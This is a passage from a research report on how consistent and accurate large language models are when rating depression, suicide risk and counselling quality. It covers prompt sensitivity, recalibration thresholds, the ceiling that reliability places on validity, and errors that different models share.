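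The rule about unmentioned symptoms is harder to settle because clinicians could reasonably differ over it. Telling models to count only explicitly reported symptoms lowered the median share flagged by 27 percentage points. The effect was large partly because the interviews seldom covered every symptom. In *EviDial* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a panel of models judged whether transcripts contained enough evidence to score each symptom. The panel found enough evidence for only 1.9% of the symptom ratings in 271 interviews from the extended version of the collection Lin used, compared with 74.1% in Chinese psychiatric interviews scored on the Hamilton scale.

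The panel applied a strict standard, counting a symptom as absent only if the participant ruled out every part of it. The two collections also differ in language and scale, so the interview format may not explain the whole gap. But when a model has to guess most of the answers, its ratings can depend more on its own tendencies. In an interview where the clinician asks about each symptom in turn, the choice of model could matter less than it did for Lin.

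Even a scale's official instructions can leave out something a model needs. The instructions for the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale didn't say that a score of 1 means the symptom is absent, so *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* added this to its prompt for all 24 symptoms.

When Lin reran Qwen2.5 7B as a compressed file in a different program, a median of 21% of decisions changed. The compression and the program changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones changed a median of 5% of decisions, but 37% for the most affected rater.

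Larger models ranked participants better, but their offsets still varied. Qwen2.5 14B had the highest median AUC, and none of its 80 configurations had an AUC below 0.78. But the share of participants it flagged ranged from 1% to 82%, depending on the configuration.

### Which kinds of consistency predict accuracy

A clinic without questionnaire answers can't calculate an AUC, so it might judge a rater by its ratings alone. One common check is Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely a rater's scores for the eight symptoms correlate. Lin's raters had a high median alpha of 0.91, but across raters, alpha had almost no correlation with AUC (0.02, and −0.06 in the new interviews). Lin suggests that a model can base all eight scores on one overall impression of a person, whether or not that impression is right.

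Agreement across rewordings was much more informative. Raters whose scores stayed similar under the other four instructions tended to have higher AUCs. The correlation was 0.71, and 0.67 in the new interviews. Agreement between simulated runs at a temperature of 1 also predicted AUC, with a correlation of 0.76. Shyr and colleagues found no link between repeatability and accuracy in diagnosis, but they compared one model's answers to different cases, while Lin compared different raters.

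Lin then tested whether a clinic could use agreement across rewordings to choose a configuration. Before checking the new interviews against the questionnaires, Lin predicted that each model's most stable configuration would beat that model's median AUC in at least 9 of 11 models. It did so in 9, and most of the gain came from avoiding letter answers. The most stable configuration beat a plain default in only 5 of the 11 models. That default used the questionnaire's own wording, digits, expected values and the participant's words. Rewording the prompt is therefore useful for spotting a fragile rater, but choosing the most stable configuration did not improve on a sensible default.

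A good AUC doesn't show that a rater is measuring depression specifically. Only 4% of Lin's raters correlated significantly more strongly with the PHQ-8 than with a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress. Participants' scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, which made it hard to distinguish the two conditions. Raters also flagged talkative participants more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted.

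Comparisons between groups also varied with the rater. On the questionnaires, women reported slightly more depression than men, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. About 16% of raters reversed the direction of this difference, and 14% produced a statistically significant difference.

### Recalibrating with 40 patients

If offsets cause most of the disagreement, a clinic could correct them by giving some of its patients the questionnaire. Lin simulated this by drawing 40 participants at random and keeping only the raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 on those 40. Lin then set each rater's threshold so that it flagged about as many of the 40 as had screened positive. If 12 had, the threshold would be the rater's twelfth-highest score. Lin tested the thresholds on the other 149 participants and repeated the procedure 200 times with different draws.

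| Rule for setting the threshold | Accuracy | Two raters disagree | Median sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold of 10 | 61% | 40% | 83% |
| Match the number of positive screens | 75% | 20% | 56% |
| Convert scores to the PHQ-8 scale by linear regression | 75% | 16% | 42% |
| Keep at least 80% of positive screens | 68% | 27% | 78% |

Matching the number of positive screens halved the disagreement and raised accuracy by 14 points. Results were almost the same on the new interviews, where accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%. The accuracy figures overstate the improvement, because a rater that flagged nobody would be right about the 70% of participants who didn't screen positive. After recalibration, the typical rater also missed 44% of positive screens, up from 17%. A clinic that mainly wants to avoid missing people might prefer the rule that keeps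 80% of positive screens, despite its lower accuracy.

Disagreement stayed at 20% when the number of labelled participants rose from 40 to 80. A new threshold changes how many people a rater flags but not the order in which it ranks them. The remaining 20% is close to the 18% disagreement Lin found when raters selected equal numbers of people.

Thresholds may also need checking when conditions change. Lin applied corrections from the original interviews to the new ones, where 34% of participants had screened positive. Subtracting each rater's old offset overcorrected, lowering the median share flagged from 51% to 23%. Thresholds set to match the number of positive screens in the original interviews did better, flagging 37%. Both sets of interviews came from one laboratory, so a different clinic could be a harder test.

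#### Leaving contested cases to a person

A clinic could also run many recalibrated raters and have a person decide the cases on which they disagree, which researchers call deferral. The majority decision had an accuracy of 78% across all participants, compared with 75% for a single rater. When Lin deferred every participant on whom fewer than 80% of raters agreed, the majority decision had an accuracy of 86% on the remaining 71% of participants.

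Most of that gain came from removing difficult cases. A single rater was 83% accurate on the same remaining participants. The rule also deferred a disproportionate number of people who had screened positive, on average 21 of 45, compared with 22 of the 104 other participants.

Among the patients who weren't deferred, the majority vote had a sensitivity of 56% and missed about 11 of the 24 positive screens, so agreement among the raters was a poor reason to reassure someone they hadn't flagged. Whether deferral helps depends on how well and how quickly a clinician assesses the deferred patients. Lin didn't estimate the cost of those reviews or of the missed cases.

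Lin added the analyses of equal numbers, recalibration and deferral after seeing the results from the new interviews, so they are exploratory. A calibration test planned in advance was less successful. Lin predicted that 40 labels would at least halve the range in the share of people flagged, but the range fell only from 100 to 58 percentage points.

### Do newer models narrow the effect?

Lin's models were small because the licence for the interviews required processing on a local computer. They also answered without writing out any reasoning, and a larger model that reasons first could behave differently. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we can't tell from the 40% disagreement whether models disagree more than clinicians would. Tests of newer models suggest that the best ones are less sensitive to wording, but the evidence that models now agree with each other is weaker.

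*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, the study that compared models with 108 clinicians, includes the closest clinical test of a prompt change. It ran all ten models with and without the rating system's definitions in the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy without definitions | Accuracy with definitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
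| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The two best models barely changed, while GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model in Lin's study, gained 14 points. Individual ratings can change even when overall accuracy stays similar. GPT-5.1 gained 5 points on the schizophrenia interview and lost 2 on the depression interview. The choice of model still mattered, since accuracy with definitions ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 across the ten models.

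*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on medical images with differently worded prompts. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with themselves almost perfectly across prompts (0.964 and 0.947), while weaker open models often changed their answers. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models got 97% to 99% of questions right on a law school admission test, whichever prompt they received. Those questions have a correct answer, so a strong model has less room for interpretation than it does when rating lost interest or empathy.

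*Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) found that wording affected the stability of psychiatric judgements. Four models estimated the risk of hospitalisation for 50 invented patients, under instructions that were neutral or that stressed logic, human impact or clinical judgement. The researchers also added up to 50 irrelevant details, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate, and measured how far each patient's average score moved from its original value.

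With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the size of this movement differed between the logical and neutral instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the logical instruction changed how fast the movement grew as the researchers added details. Both effects were statistically significant, but they may not have been large enough to change a patient's care. The instructions also asked for somewhat different judgements, and the models read lists of facts about patients instead of interviews.

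Bentley and colleagues compared four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the chatbot conversations about suicide risk. Each model's ratings were consistent over five runs, with an alpha of 0.92 to 0.98, but agreement between models was lower, at 0.78. That is about the same as the clinicians' 0.77, and much better than Lin's results might suggest. The models all followed a detailed 30-item form, which probably left less room for interpretation than an instruction like "rate this participant on the PHQ-8".

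For newer models, the best estimate of how much the choice of model affects scores still comes from essay scoring. In Sunkavalli's audit, the choice of model explained 16.7% of the variance in scores, second to differences between essays. In Lin's study, it explained more of the variance than differences between participants did. Newer models may not be the main reason for the smaller share in Sunkavalli's audit, because the audit used one scoring guide for all the models and an essay contains everything a rater needs to score it.

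Rewording that guide changed the models' order of harshness considerably in English but hardly at all in Portuguese. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that changes to the framing or scoring guide altered the decisions or ratings of three models that return structured decisions, even when repeated runs and rankings were stable. To find out whether newer models still have this problem when rating clinical interviews, researchers would need to repeat Lin's comparison with them and have clinicians rate the same transcripts.

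## When consistency improves a rating and when it repeats an error

A clinic that uses one model, one prompt and one answer format will get more consistent scores than one that keeps changing them. There is good evidence that consistency alone can make a judgement more accurate. Some of the best evidence long predates language models and comes from a psychologist who replaced clinicians with equations that imitated them.

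### Equations that beat the clinicians they copied

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg could check these ratings against the patients' existing diagnoses, which were all clearly either psychosis or neurosis (an older term for conditions such as anxiety).

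For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted that person's ratings from a weighted sum of the 11 scores. The weights describe how much importance the psychologist usually gave each scale. Goldberg didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the equations. He then used each equation in place of the psychologist to rate the patients.

| Rater | Correlation with the actual diagnosis |
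|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical equation copied from a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best possible weights, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

Of the 29 equations, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When Goldberg fitted the equations to about 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, 79% were still more accurate than their psychologist.

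Goldberg's explanation was that the equations removed what Kahneman and colleagues later called occasion noise. Psychologists get tired, bored or distracted, but an equation always applies the same weights. The study's design had already removed differences in leniency, because every psychologist had to put the same share of patients on each step of the scale.

In the published figures, a typical equation's ratings correlated 0.77 with the psychologist's own and 0.31 with the diagnosis. If the equation had left out only noise, the psychologist's ratings would have correlated 0.24 with the diagnosis (0.31 × 0.77). They actually correlated 0.28, so the equation also left out some real insight, perhaps about combinations of scales that a weighted sum can't express. Removing the noise raised the correlation with the diagnosis by about 0.07 and losing the insight lowered it by about 0.04, for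 a net gain of 0.03.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' judgments helped more, because it cancelled much of the noise and kept the insight they shared. An equation fitted to that average didn't improve on it.

The equations also reproduced the psychologists' mistakes about which scales mattered. Consistency closed only about a sixth of the gap between the typical psychologist's 0.28 and the 0.46 achieved with the best weights. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's earlier warning that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, an equation built from their judgements will contain it too.

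The weights in each of these equations came from a psychologist whose ratings had some validity. A language model's way of scoring comes instead from its training and its prompt, so its consistency is an advantage only if that way of scoring is reasonably good.

### How reliability limits validity

Goldberg's result fits a general rule. If each score is a stable part plus random noise, the noise weakens the correlation between a rating and a criterion:

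correlation = correlation of the stable parts × √(rating's reliability × criterion's reliability)

The stable parts can't correlate at more than 1, which sets an upper limit:

correlation ≤ √(rating's reliability × criterion's reliability)

A rating with a reliability of 0.25 can correlate at most √0.25, or 0.50, with a perfectly reliable criterion. A rating with a reliability of 0.96 could reach 0.98. Raising reliability from 0.25 to 0.96 therefore nearly doubles the highest validity the ratings could have.

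Noise in the criterion also lowers the highest correlation a model can reach, as with the single experts discussed earlier. *TherapyGym* (2026) describes a model that rates therapists on 11 skills from a standard cognitive therapy scale. The model's scores correlated 0.56 with experts' on average, and the paper compares this with a human reliability of 0.59 from a 1986 study. However, a criterion with a reliability of 0.59 allows a correlation of up to √0.59, or 0.77. If the new experts were as reliable as the earlier ones and the model's scores contained no noise, removing the noise from the experts' ratings would raise the correlation to 0.56 / 0.77, or 0.73. The model could therefore still differ from the experts in ways that noise doesn't explain.

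#### A high limit guarantees nothing

A program that scored depression by counting the words in a transcript would have a reliability of 1. Its scores could in principle correlate perfectly with a perfect measure of depression, but there is no reason to expect that they would.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a case outside medicine in which a model rated consistently but agreed poorly with humans. LLaMA-3-8B, a small older model, scored each of 300 chatbot answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave 97.3% of them exactly the same score every time, but its scores correlated only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters. The human raters correlated 0.967 with one another, so noise in their ratings explains almost none of the model's low correlation with them.

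Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, found the same pattern in a clinical task. They recorded 111 people in Scotland describing their daily lives during the Covid lockdown, and three small models estimated each person's anxiety and depression from the transcript. Repeated runs of one model, Gemma-2-9B, had an ICC of about 0.95, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with participants' own answers to an anxiety and depression questionnaire. The recordings lasted a minute or two and averaged 152 words, so the correlation may be low partly because of what people didn't mention.

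Another model, Phi-4, often cited "erm" as evidence of anxiety. Its prompt told it to look for hesitation, but half the participants were 62 or older, and Loweimi and colleagues cite evidence that hesitation in older people's speech doesn't indicate anxiety. A second run would count the same "erm" again. When a speech recogniser left out many of these hesitations, Phi-4's correlation with reported anxiety rose from 0.47 to 0.50. But it fell to 0.43 with another version of the recogniser, so the evidence that counting hesitations made the ratings less accurate is weak.

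Agreement between two models can also be misleading. Phi-4's and Gemma's anxiety scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, far more than either correlated with the participants' answers. A clinic that used one model to check the other would have been reassured, even though both could have been making the same mistakes.

### Bias that averaging doesn't remove

A constant offset doesn't affect correlations, but it counts toward mean squared error (bias squared plus variance, as before). Suppose a clinician's HAM-D scores for a patient have no bias and a standard deviation of 4 points, while a model's scores are 3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

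| Rating | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| One model run | 9 | 0.25 | 9.25 |
| Average of three independent clinicians | 0 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Average of ten model runs | 9 | 0.025 | 9.03 |

The model is biased but still more accurate than one clinician. The average of two clinicians would be more accurate than the model, because its error is 8 and averaging more model runs cannot bring the model's error below 9. This assumes the clinicians share no bias. If they also scored the patient 3 points too high, the average of three clinicians would have an error of 14.33, and the model would again be more accurate.

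Mean squared error also doesn't show how errors affect decisions. Suppose a drug trial admits patients who score 20 or more, and this patient's true score is 18. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the clinician would wrongly admit the patient about 31% of the time and the model about 98% of the time. Running the model again would nearly always repeat the mistake. For a patient whose true score is 14, the clinician would make the wrong decision about 7% of the time and the model almost never. The model's wrong decisions almost all involve patients just below the threshold.

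A clinic that knew about the 3-point bias could correct for it by subtraction only if it were the same for every patient. If a model scores half the patients 3 points too high and the other half 3 points too low, its average bias is zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing. Every patient's score is still wrong by 3 points, and the model will repeat the error on each run, as GPT-4o did when it scored every scripted patient 0 for weight loss.

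### Four models and fifteen experts

Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, measured both repeatability and agreement with experts on 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. AI models played both the counsellor and a client with a problem at work. There were three counsellors, and each had one session with each of six clients:

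- GPT-4-turbo with a one-line instruction to be supportive and encouraging
- GPT-4-turbo with detailed instructions to reflect the client's words back twice before each question and to ask the questions in a fixed order
- Claude 3 Opus with the same detailed instructions

Fifteen counselling experts, eleven of them with at least ten years' experience, rated the sessions without knowing which counsellor had conducted each one. They gave scores from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for four aspects of motivational interviewing, including empathy and partnership (how far the counsellor works with the client as an equal). Each session received 8 to 10 expert ratings.

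Four models available in mid-2026 then scored every session three times on the same scales. Their single-run ICCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 across models and scales. All four scored overall quality higher than the experts did, by an average of 1.17 to 1.93 points.

| Average score for overall quality | Experts | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
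| GPT-4-turbo, one-line instruction | 2.39 | 4.61 | 4.72 | 4.03 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo, detailed instructions | 3.22 | 4.14 | 4.92 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| Claude 3 Opus, detailed instructions | 3.25 | 4.69 | 5.00 | 4.36 | 4.53 |

Gemini gave all six of the Claude counsellor's sessions a score of 5.00 on every run, while the experts' average was 3.25. Those scores were perfectly repeatable but didn't distinguish better sessions from worse ones. Gemini's ICC for overall quality was still only 0.51, because nearly all its scores were close to the maximum and differed little between sessions.

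The experts and the models disagreed partly about which counsellor was better. The experts rated GPT-4-turbo 0.83 points higher with the detailed instructions than with the one-line instruction, while GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 each rated it about half a point lower with the detailed instructions. Subtracting a constant from the models' scores would not correct the order. Anyone who had used either model to choose between the instructions would have picked the one-line instruction, which the experts rated lower. These averages cover only six sessions per counsellor.

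The partnership scores show most clearly that a model can be repeatable without agreeing with experts. All four models were highly repeatable on this scale, with ICCs from 0.90 to 0.95. Gemini had the highest ICC, but its scores were furthest from the experts', with an average difference of 0.92 points. It scored the counsellor with the one-line instruction 0.59 points below the experts' average, and the other two counsellors 0.76 and 1.22 points above it. Claude Opus 4.8 was closest to the experts, with an average difference of 0.21 points, despite having the lowest ICC.

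These scores came from the models' highest reasoning settings. Kiuchi and colleagues also tested three of the models at lower settings. The extra reasoning didn't bring any of the three closer to the experts, and with it Claude Opus 4.8's offset on overall quality grew from 0.83 to 1.17 points.

#### What the models rewarded

The models gave a written reason with each score, often citing respectful wording, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan as strengths. The experts criticised the same counsellors for giving advice too early, reflecting emotions only superficially and doing too little to draw out clients' own reasons for change.

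In one session, a man in his twenties said he went to the gym to relieve stress but still felt something unsettled deep inside. The counsellor with the one-line instruction suggested that the problem remained unsolved and recommended the human resources department, a company consultation service and a professional counsellor, without asking what the feeling was. The two spent most of the rest of the session thanking and encouraging each other.

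A model's written reasons may not show what produced its score. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes mentioned formulaic wording and a lack of emotional depth but still gave a high score.

*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) found a similar preference in an automatic judge that scored 19 AI counsellors. When clients resisted, general-purpose models got the highest scores on most measures, although they mostly avoided the resistance by explaining things and asking for information. The paper argues that the judge rewarded fluency and avoidance. Its authors have a stake in that conclusion because they also present a rival counselling system that they consider better at handling resistance.

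#### How far to trust the panel

The experts were much less consistent with one another than the models were with themselves. A single expert's reliability was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales. Given the limit above, one expert's ratings could hardly correlate above about 0.5 with any other measure. Averaging nine experts' ratings raises the reliability to between 0.69 and 0.76, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

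The exception was "softening sustain talk", responding well to a client's arguments against change. A single expert's reliability was 0.03, and even nine experts would reach only about 0.22. The simulated clients seldom resisted, so the experts had little to judge, but the models still gave average scores of 4 or more.

Random error can't easily explain why the models scored overall quality more than a point higher than the experts did, because such errors mostly cancel out over the experts' 162 ratings. But the whole panel could have scored too harshly. The experts hadn't practised scoring together, and some were coauthors of the study. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore call the panel a professional comparison standard, not an error-free one.

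### Edits that should and shouldn't change a score

Researchers who don't have an expert score can still learn something about a rater by editing the text and checking whether the rating changes. In the invented interview, changing "football" to "choir" shouldn't affect the sleep score, but changing "four nights" to "three nights" should lower it from 2 to 1. Researchers need both kinds of edit to test construct validity, which is the extent to which a score follows the quality it is supposed to measure.

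*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how a rater responds to edits. Invariance is the share of irrelevant edits that leave the verdict the same, and sensitivity is the share of relevant edits that change it. A rater who never changes a verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one who changes it after every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Neither measure limits the other, so a rater with high invariance may have high or low sensitivity.

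In their experiment, which was not clinical, seven models judged whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Some relevant edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident, for example by deleting "may". The irrelevant edits changed the formatting, the level of formality or the order of the clauses. Three people compared the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which, and Chen and colleagues kept only the edits that a majority judged to have the intended effect. This left 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits.

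Each model gave a graded score, and the researchers chose a cut-off that kept the model's invariance at 0.90 or above. Average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319, so the models failed to detect about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. Sensitivity was higher for edits that widened a claim (0.383) than for edits that made it more confident (0.262). Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time.

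Several of the models were small or inexpensive, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a sensitivity of 0.561. A larger model might do better, and a change in the number of bad nights may be easier to notice than a missing "may". So the experiment doesn't show how sensitive a current model would be to a change in a patient's symptoms. Its results are still a reason to test clinical raters with small edits, such as deleting the "maybe" from "maybe four nights a week".

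*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) changed the tone of patient descriptions and kept only the cases in which most clinicians' recommendation stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy on one triage question still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded uncertain. On another question, a Qwen model's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the patient used colourful language.

Tone may not fully explain the drop in accuracy. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that similar rewrites of a case typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained. A neutral paraphrase that changed as much might also have lowered accuracy, so researchers need to test one before attributing the drop to tone.

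A clinical test should also include edits that target known weaknesses. Lin's raters tended to flag talkative people, and their ratings seldom tracked depression more closely than post-traumatic stress. A researcher could make a patient's answers longer without adding symptoms, or add a flashback without changing the patient's mood, and check that the depression score stays the same.

Another option is to compare groups that should differ. *Rolling With Resistance* checked whether its automatic judge gave higher attunement scores to motivational interviewing sessions that experts had rated high quality than to those they had rated low quality. It usually did, with a separation equivalent to an AUC of about 0.86. This is useful evidence, but telling good sessions from bad ones is easier than ranking two average ones.

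### If the experts are wrong

One objection to most of this evidence is that experts can be biased too. A model that diagnosed schizophrenia less often than American psychiatrists did in the 1960s might have been right, even though its diagnoses would have differed from those of any panel of them.

The objection shows that when a model and a panel disagree, either could be mistaken, but it isn't evidence that the model is right. Models learn from text that includes clinicians' writing, so they may have the same biases as clinicians, and they can also make errors that no clinician would. Someone who rejects the panel's ratings as the standard therefore needs another one for judging the model.

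Experts can't provide a standard for judging a model when they hardly agree with each other. In *EMPATH* (2026), two psychologists compared conversations from two emotional-support chatbots and chose which they preferred. They agreed on 47% of 17 comparisons, about as often as they would by chance. A model agreed with one psychologist on 76% of 21 comparisons and with the other on 60% of 15. *EMPATH* treats the psychologists' agreement with each other as a ceiling and notes that the model met or exceeded it, but exceeding chance-level agreement doesn't show that the model met a standard they shared. At most, the model's preferences resembled those of one psychologist, and 21 comparisons are too few to be sure even of that.

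#### Later outcomes

The most direct standard for a rating of risk is the patient's later outcome, such as whether they attempt suicide in the following months. This standard doesn't depend on a panel's opinion, but such events are rare, so a study needs many patients and a long follow-up. Treatment also changes the outcome. If a high score prompts a clinician to act and the patient stays safe, the score will look like a false alarm even if it was correct.

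Later events are a less direct test of a severity rating, because a patient correctly rated as severely depressed today can recover within a month. Some apparent outcomes are themselves opinions. Goldberg's criterion, for example, was a clinical diagnosis, and the study included only patients whose diagnosis was clear.

#### Response to treatment

If a drug is known to work, depression scores should fall more in patients who take it than in those who take a placebo. Researchers could have a model and clinicians rate the same interviews from a placebo-controlled trial of the drug and see whose scores separate the groups better. A clearer separation would suggest that the scores contain less noise or detect improvement better. The researchers would have to remove any mention of side effects, because a model could otherwise separate the groups by picking up on dry mouth or nausea.

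Ratings of therapy quality are harder to test this way. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) measures only how closely counsellors follow motivational interviewing, and assumes that following it closely is associated with better treatment results. It also cautions that users' approval of a counsellor isn't necessarily linked to clinical improvement. Even perfectly accurate ratings of therapists' skill might predict improvement poorly, because skilled therapists may see the patients who are hardest to help.

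#### Cases with known answers

Researchers can also write texts for which they know the correct rating. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote 210 short answers to science questions. Each had a checklist of ten facts, and Zhu controlled which of them the answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked which facts were present. It credited 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors were giving credit for missing facts.

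A common measure of internal consistency would not have revealed this, because it was 0.52 for both the model's marks and the correct ones. In simulations, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with the same error rate, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

In a clinical version, a writer could vary how many nights a patient sleeps badly, or whether the patient mentions losing weight. The writer would have to check that the interview matches the plan, especially if a model plays the patient. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients whose real questionnaire scores had been published. The simulated patients' answers were very stable, and 30% of the item scores were identical in all 50 runs. But their overall scores were consistently higher than the real ones, with the largest gaps for the mildest cases. A rater who read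 such an interview correctly would seem to be exaggerating the patient's symptoms when compared with the real scores.

Known answers work best for facts that a patient can state. A writer can intend a reply to be warm, but whether it seems warm depends on the reader, so a panel is still the most direct standard for rating qualities like empathy. The difference between American and British diagnoses of schizophrenia is a good reason to choose panel members from more than one clinical tradition.

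## What is lost when one model replaces many human raters

Suppose the ten clinicians in a mental health service all tend to misjudge older people who hesitate a lot when they speak, but some score them too high and others too low. Individual patients still get wrong scores, but many of the errors cancel in the service's average for these patients. A patient who gets a poor rating can also ask a different clinician for a second opinion. If one model rates everyone, it can make the same error with every such patient, and a second rating from it will probably repeat the first.

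How much cancels depends on how far the raters share their errors. If each rater's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two raters' errors correlate at ρ, the error in the mean of k raters has this variance:

variance = σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

If ten raters make independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the variance of their mean error is 16 / 10 = 1.6, a standard deviation of 1.26 points. If their errors correlate at 0.6, the variance is 16 × (1 + 9 × 0.6) / 10 = 10.24, a standard deviation of 3.2 points. More raters would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below the correlation times the variance of one rater's errors, or 0.6 × 16 = 9.6.

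The same formula gives the number of independent raters that would do as well:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

When raters' errors correlate at 0.6, averaging ten raters is about as accurate as averaging 1.6 independent ones. Clinicians' errors also correlate, as the American psychiatrists' broad use of "schizophrenia" showed. At a correlation of 0.2, the mean of ten clinicians would have an error of 2.1 points, so a single model with an error of 2 points would be slightly more accurate. Replacing many raters with one therefore loses the most accuracy when the clinicians' errors are nearly independent and the model is no more accurate than a typical clinician.

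### How often models make the same mistakes

A service could use several models instead of one, but this helps only if they make mistakes on different cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 349 models and the other from 71. When two models in the 71-model collection both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Chance alone would produce a match a third of the time, since each question had three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

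Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to clinical rating because people can reasonably disagree about the answer. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings used as the reference. If a person rated a résumé too low, every model that rated it correctly would seem to have rated it too high.

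In a simulated job market, 20 employers each interviewed their top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, but if one model underrated an applicant, the others were likely to do so too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument about banks and employers that share one model, and the argument would also apply to a patient who seeks help at several clinics.

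Newer studies have calculated how many independent raters a panel of models is worth.

| Panel | Models' ratings combined | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

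The top row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Reasoning step by step made their errors more alike.

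Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters on the same kinds of question. People also shared errors, though less than the models did. In these figures, any minority view counts as an error, even where the 100 people were almost evenly split.

The other rows come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. Adding small models to leading ones gave the panel more independent information but did not always make it more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at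 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right and the best single model got 90.5%. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *CGBench* (2025), a test of clinical genetics, models tended to fail on the same items but gave different wrong answers, so a user could at least have taken their disagreement as a warning.

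None of these studies measured shared errors on clinical interviews, but the simulated counselling sessions described earlier suggest that models can err in the same direction. All four models scored overall quality more than a point above the experts' average, so the average of the four would have been more than a point above it too. The models in Lin's study disagreed about many patients, but mostly because some were more lenient than others. Averaging evens out those differences in leniency but doesn't correct errors that all the models make.

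A clinician may add more independent information than a second model would. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a study of 2,133 written cases in which models' errors were more like each other's than like physicians'. It recommends that each clinic measure the overlap in errors on its own cases, since some cases are hard for both physicians and models.

### When disagreement is information

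Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that it is often a mistake to count every departure from the reference as an error, as this report has so far. Plank separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, where the text is ambiguous or more than one answer is reasonable. A majority vote discards both, so training and testing a model against the winning label rewards it for ignoring the other reasonable answers. Plank cites a study of sentence pairs that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

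For example, doctors split between obsessive–compulsive disorder and schizophrenia on one written case. A vote would record only obsessive–compulsive disorder, so whoever treated the patient wouldn't know that more than a third of the doctors had suspected a psychotic illness.

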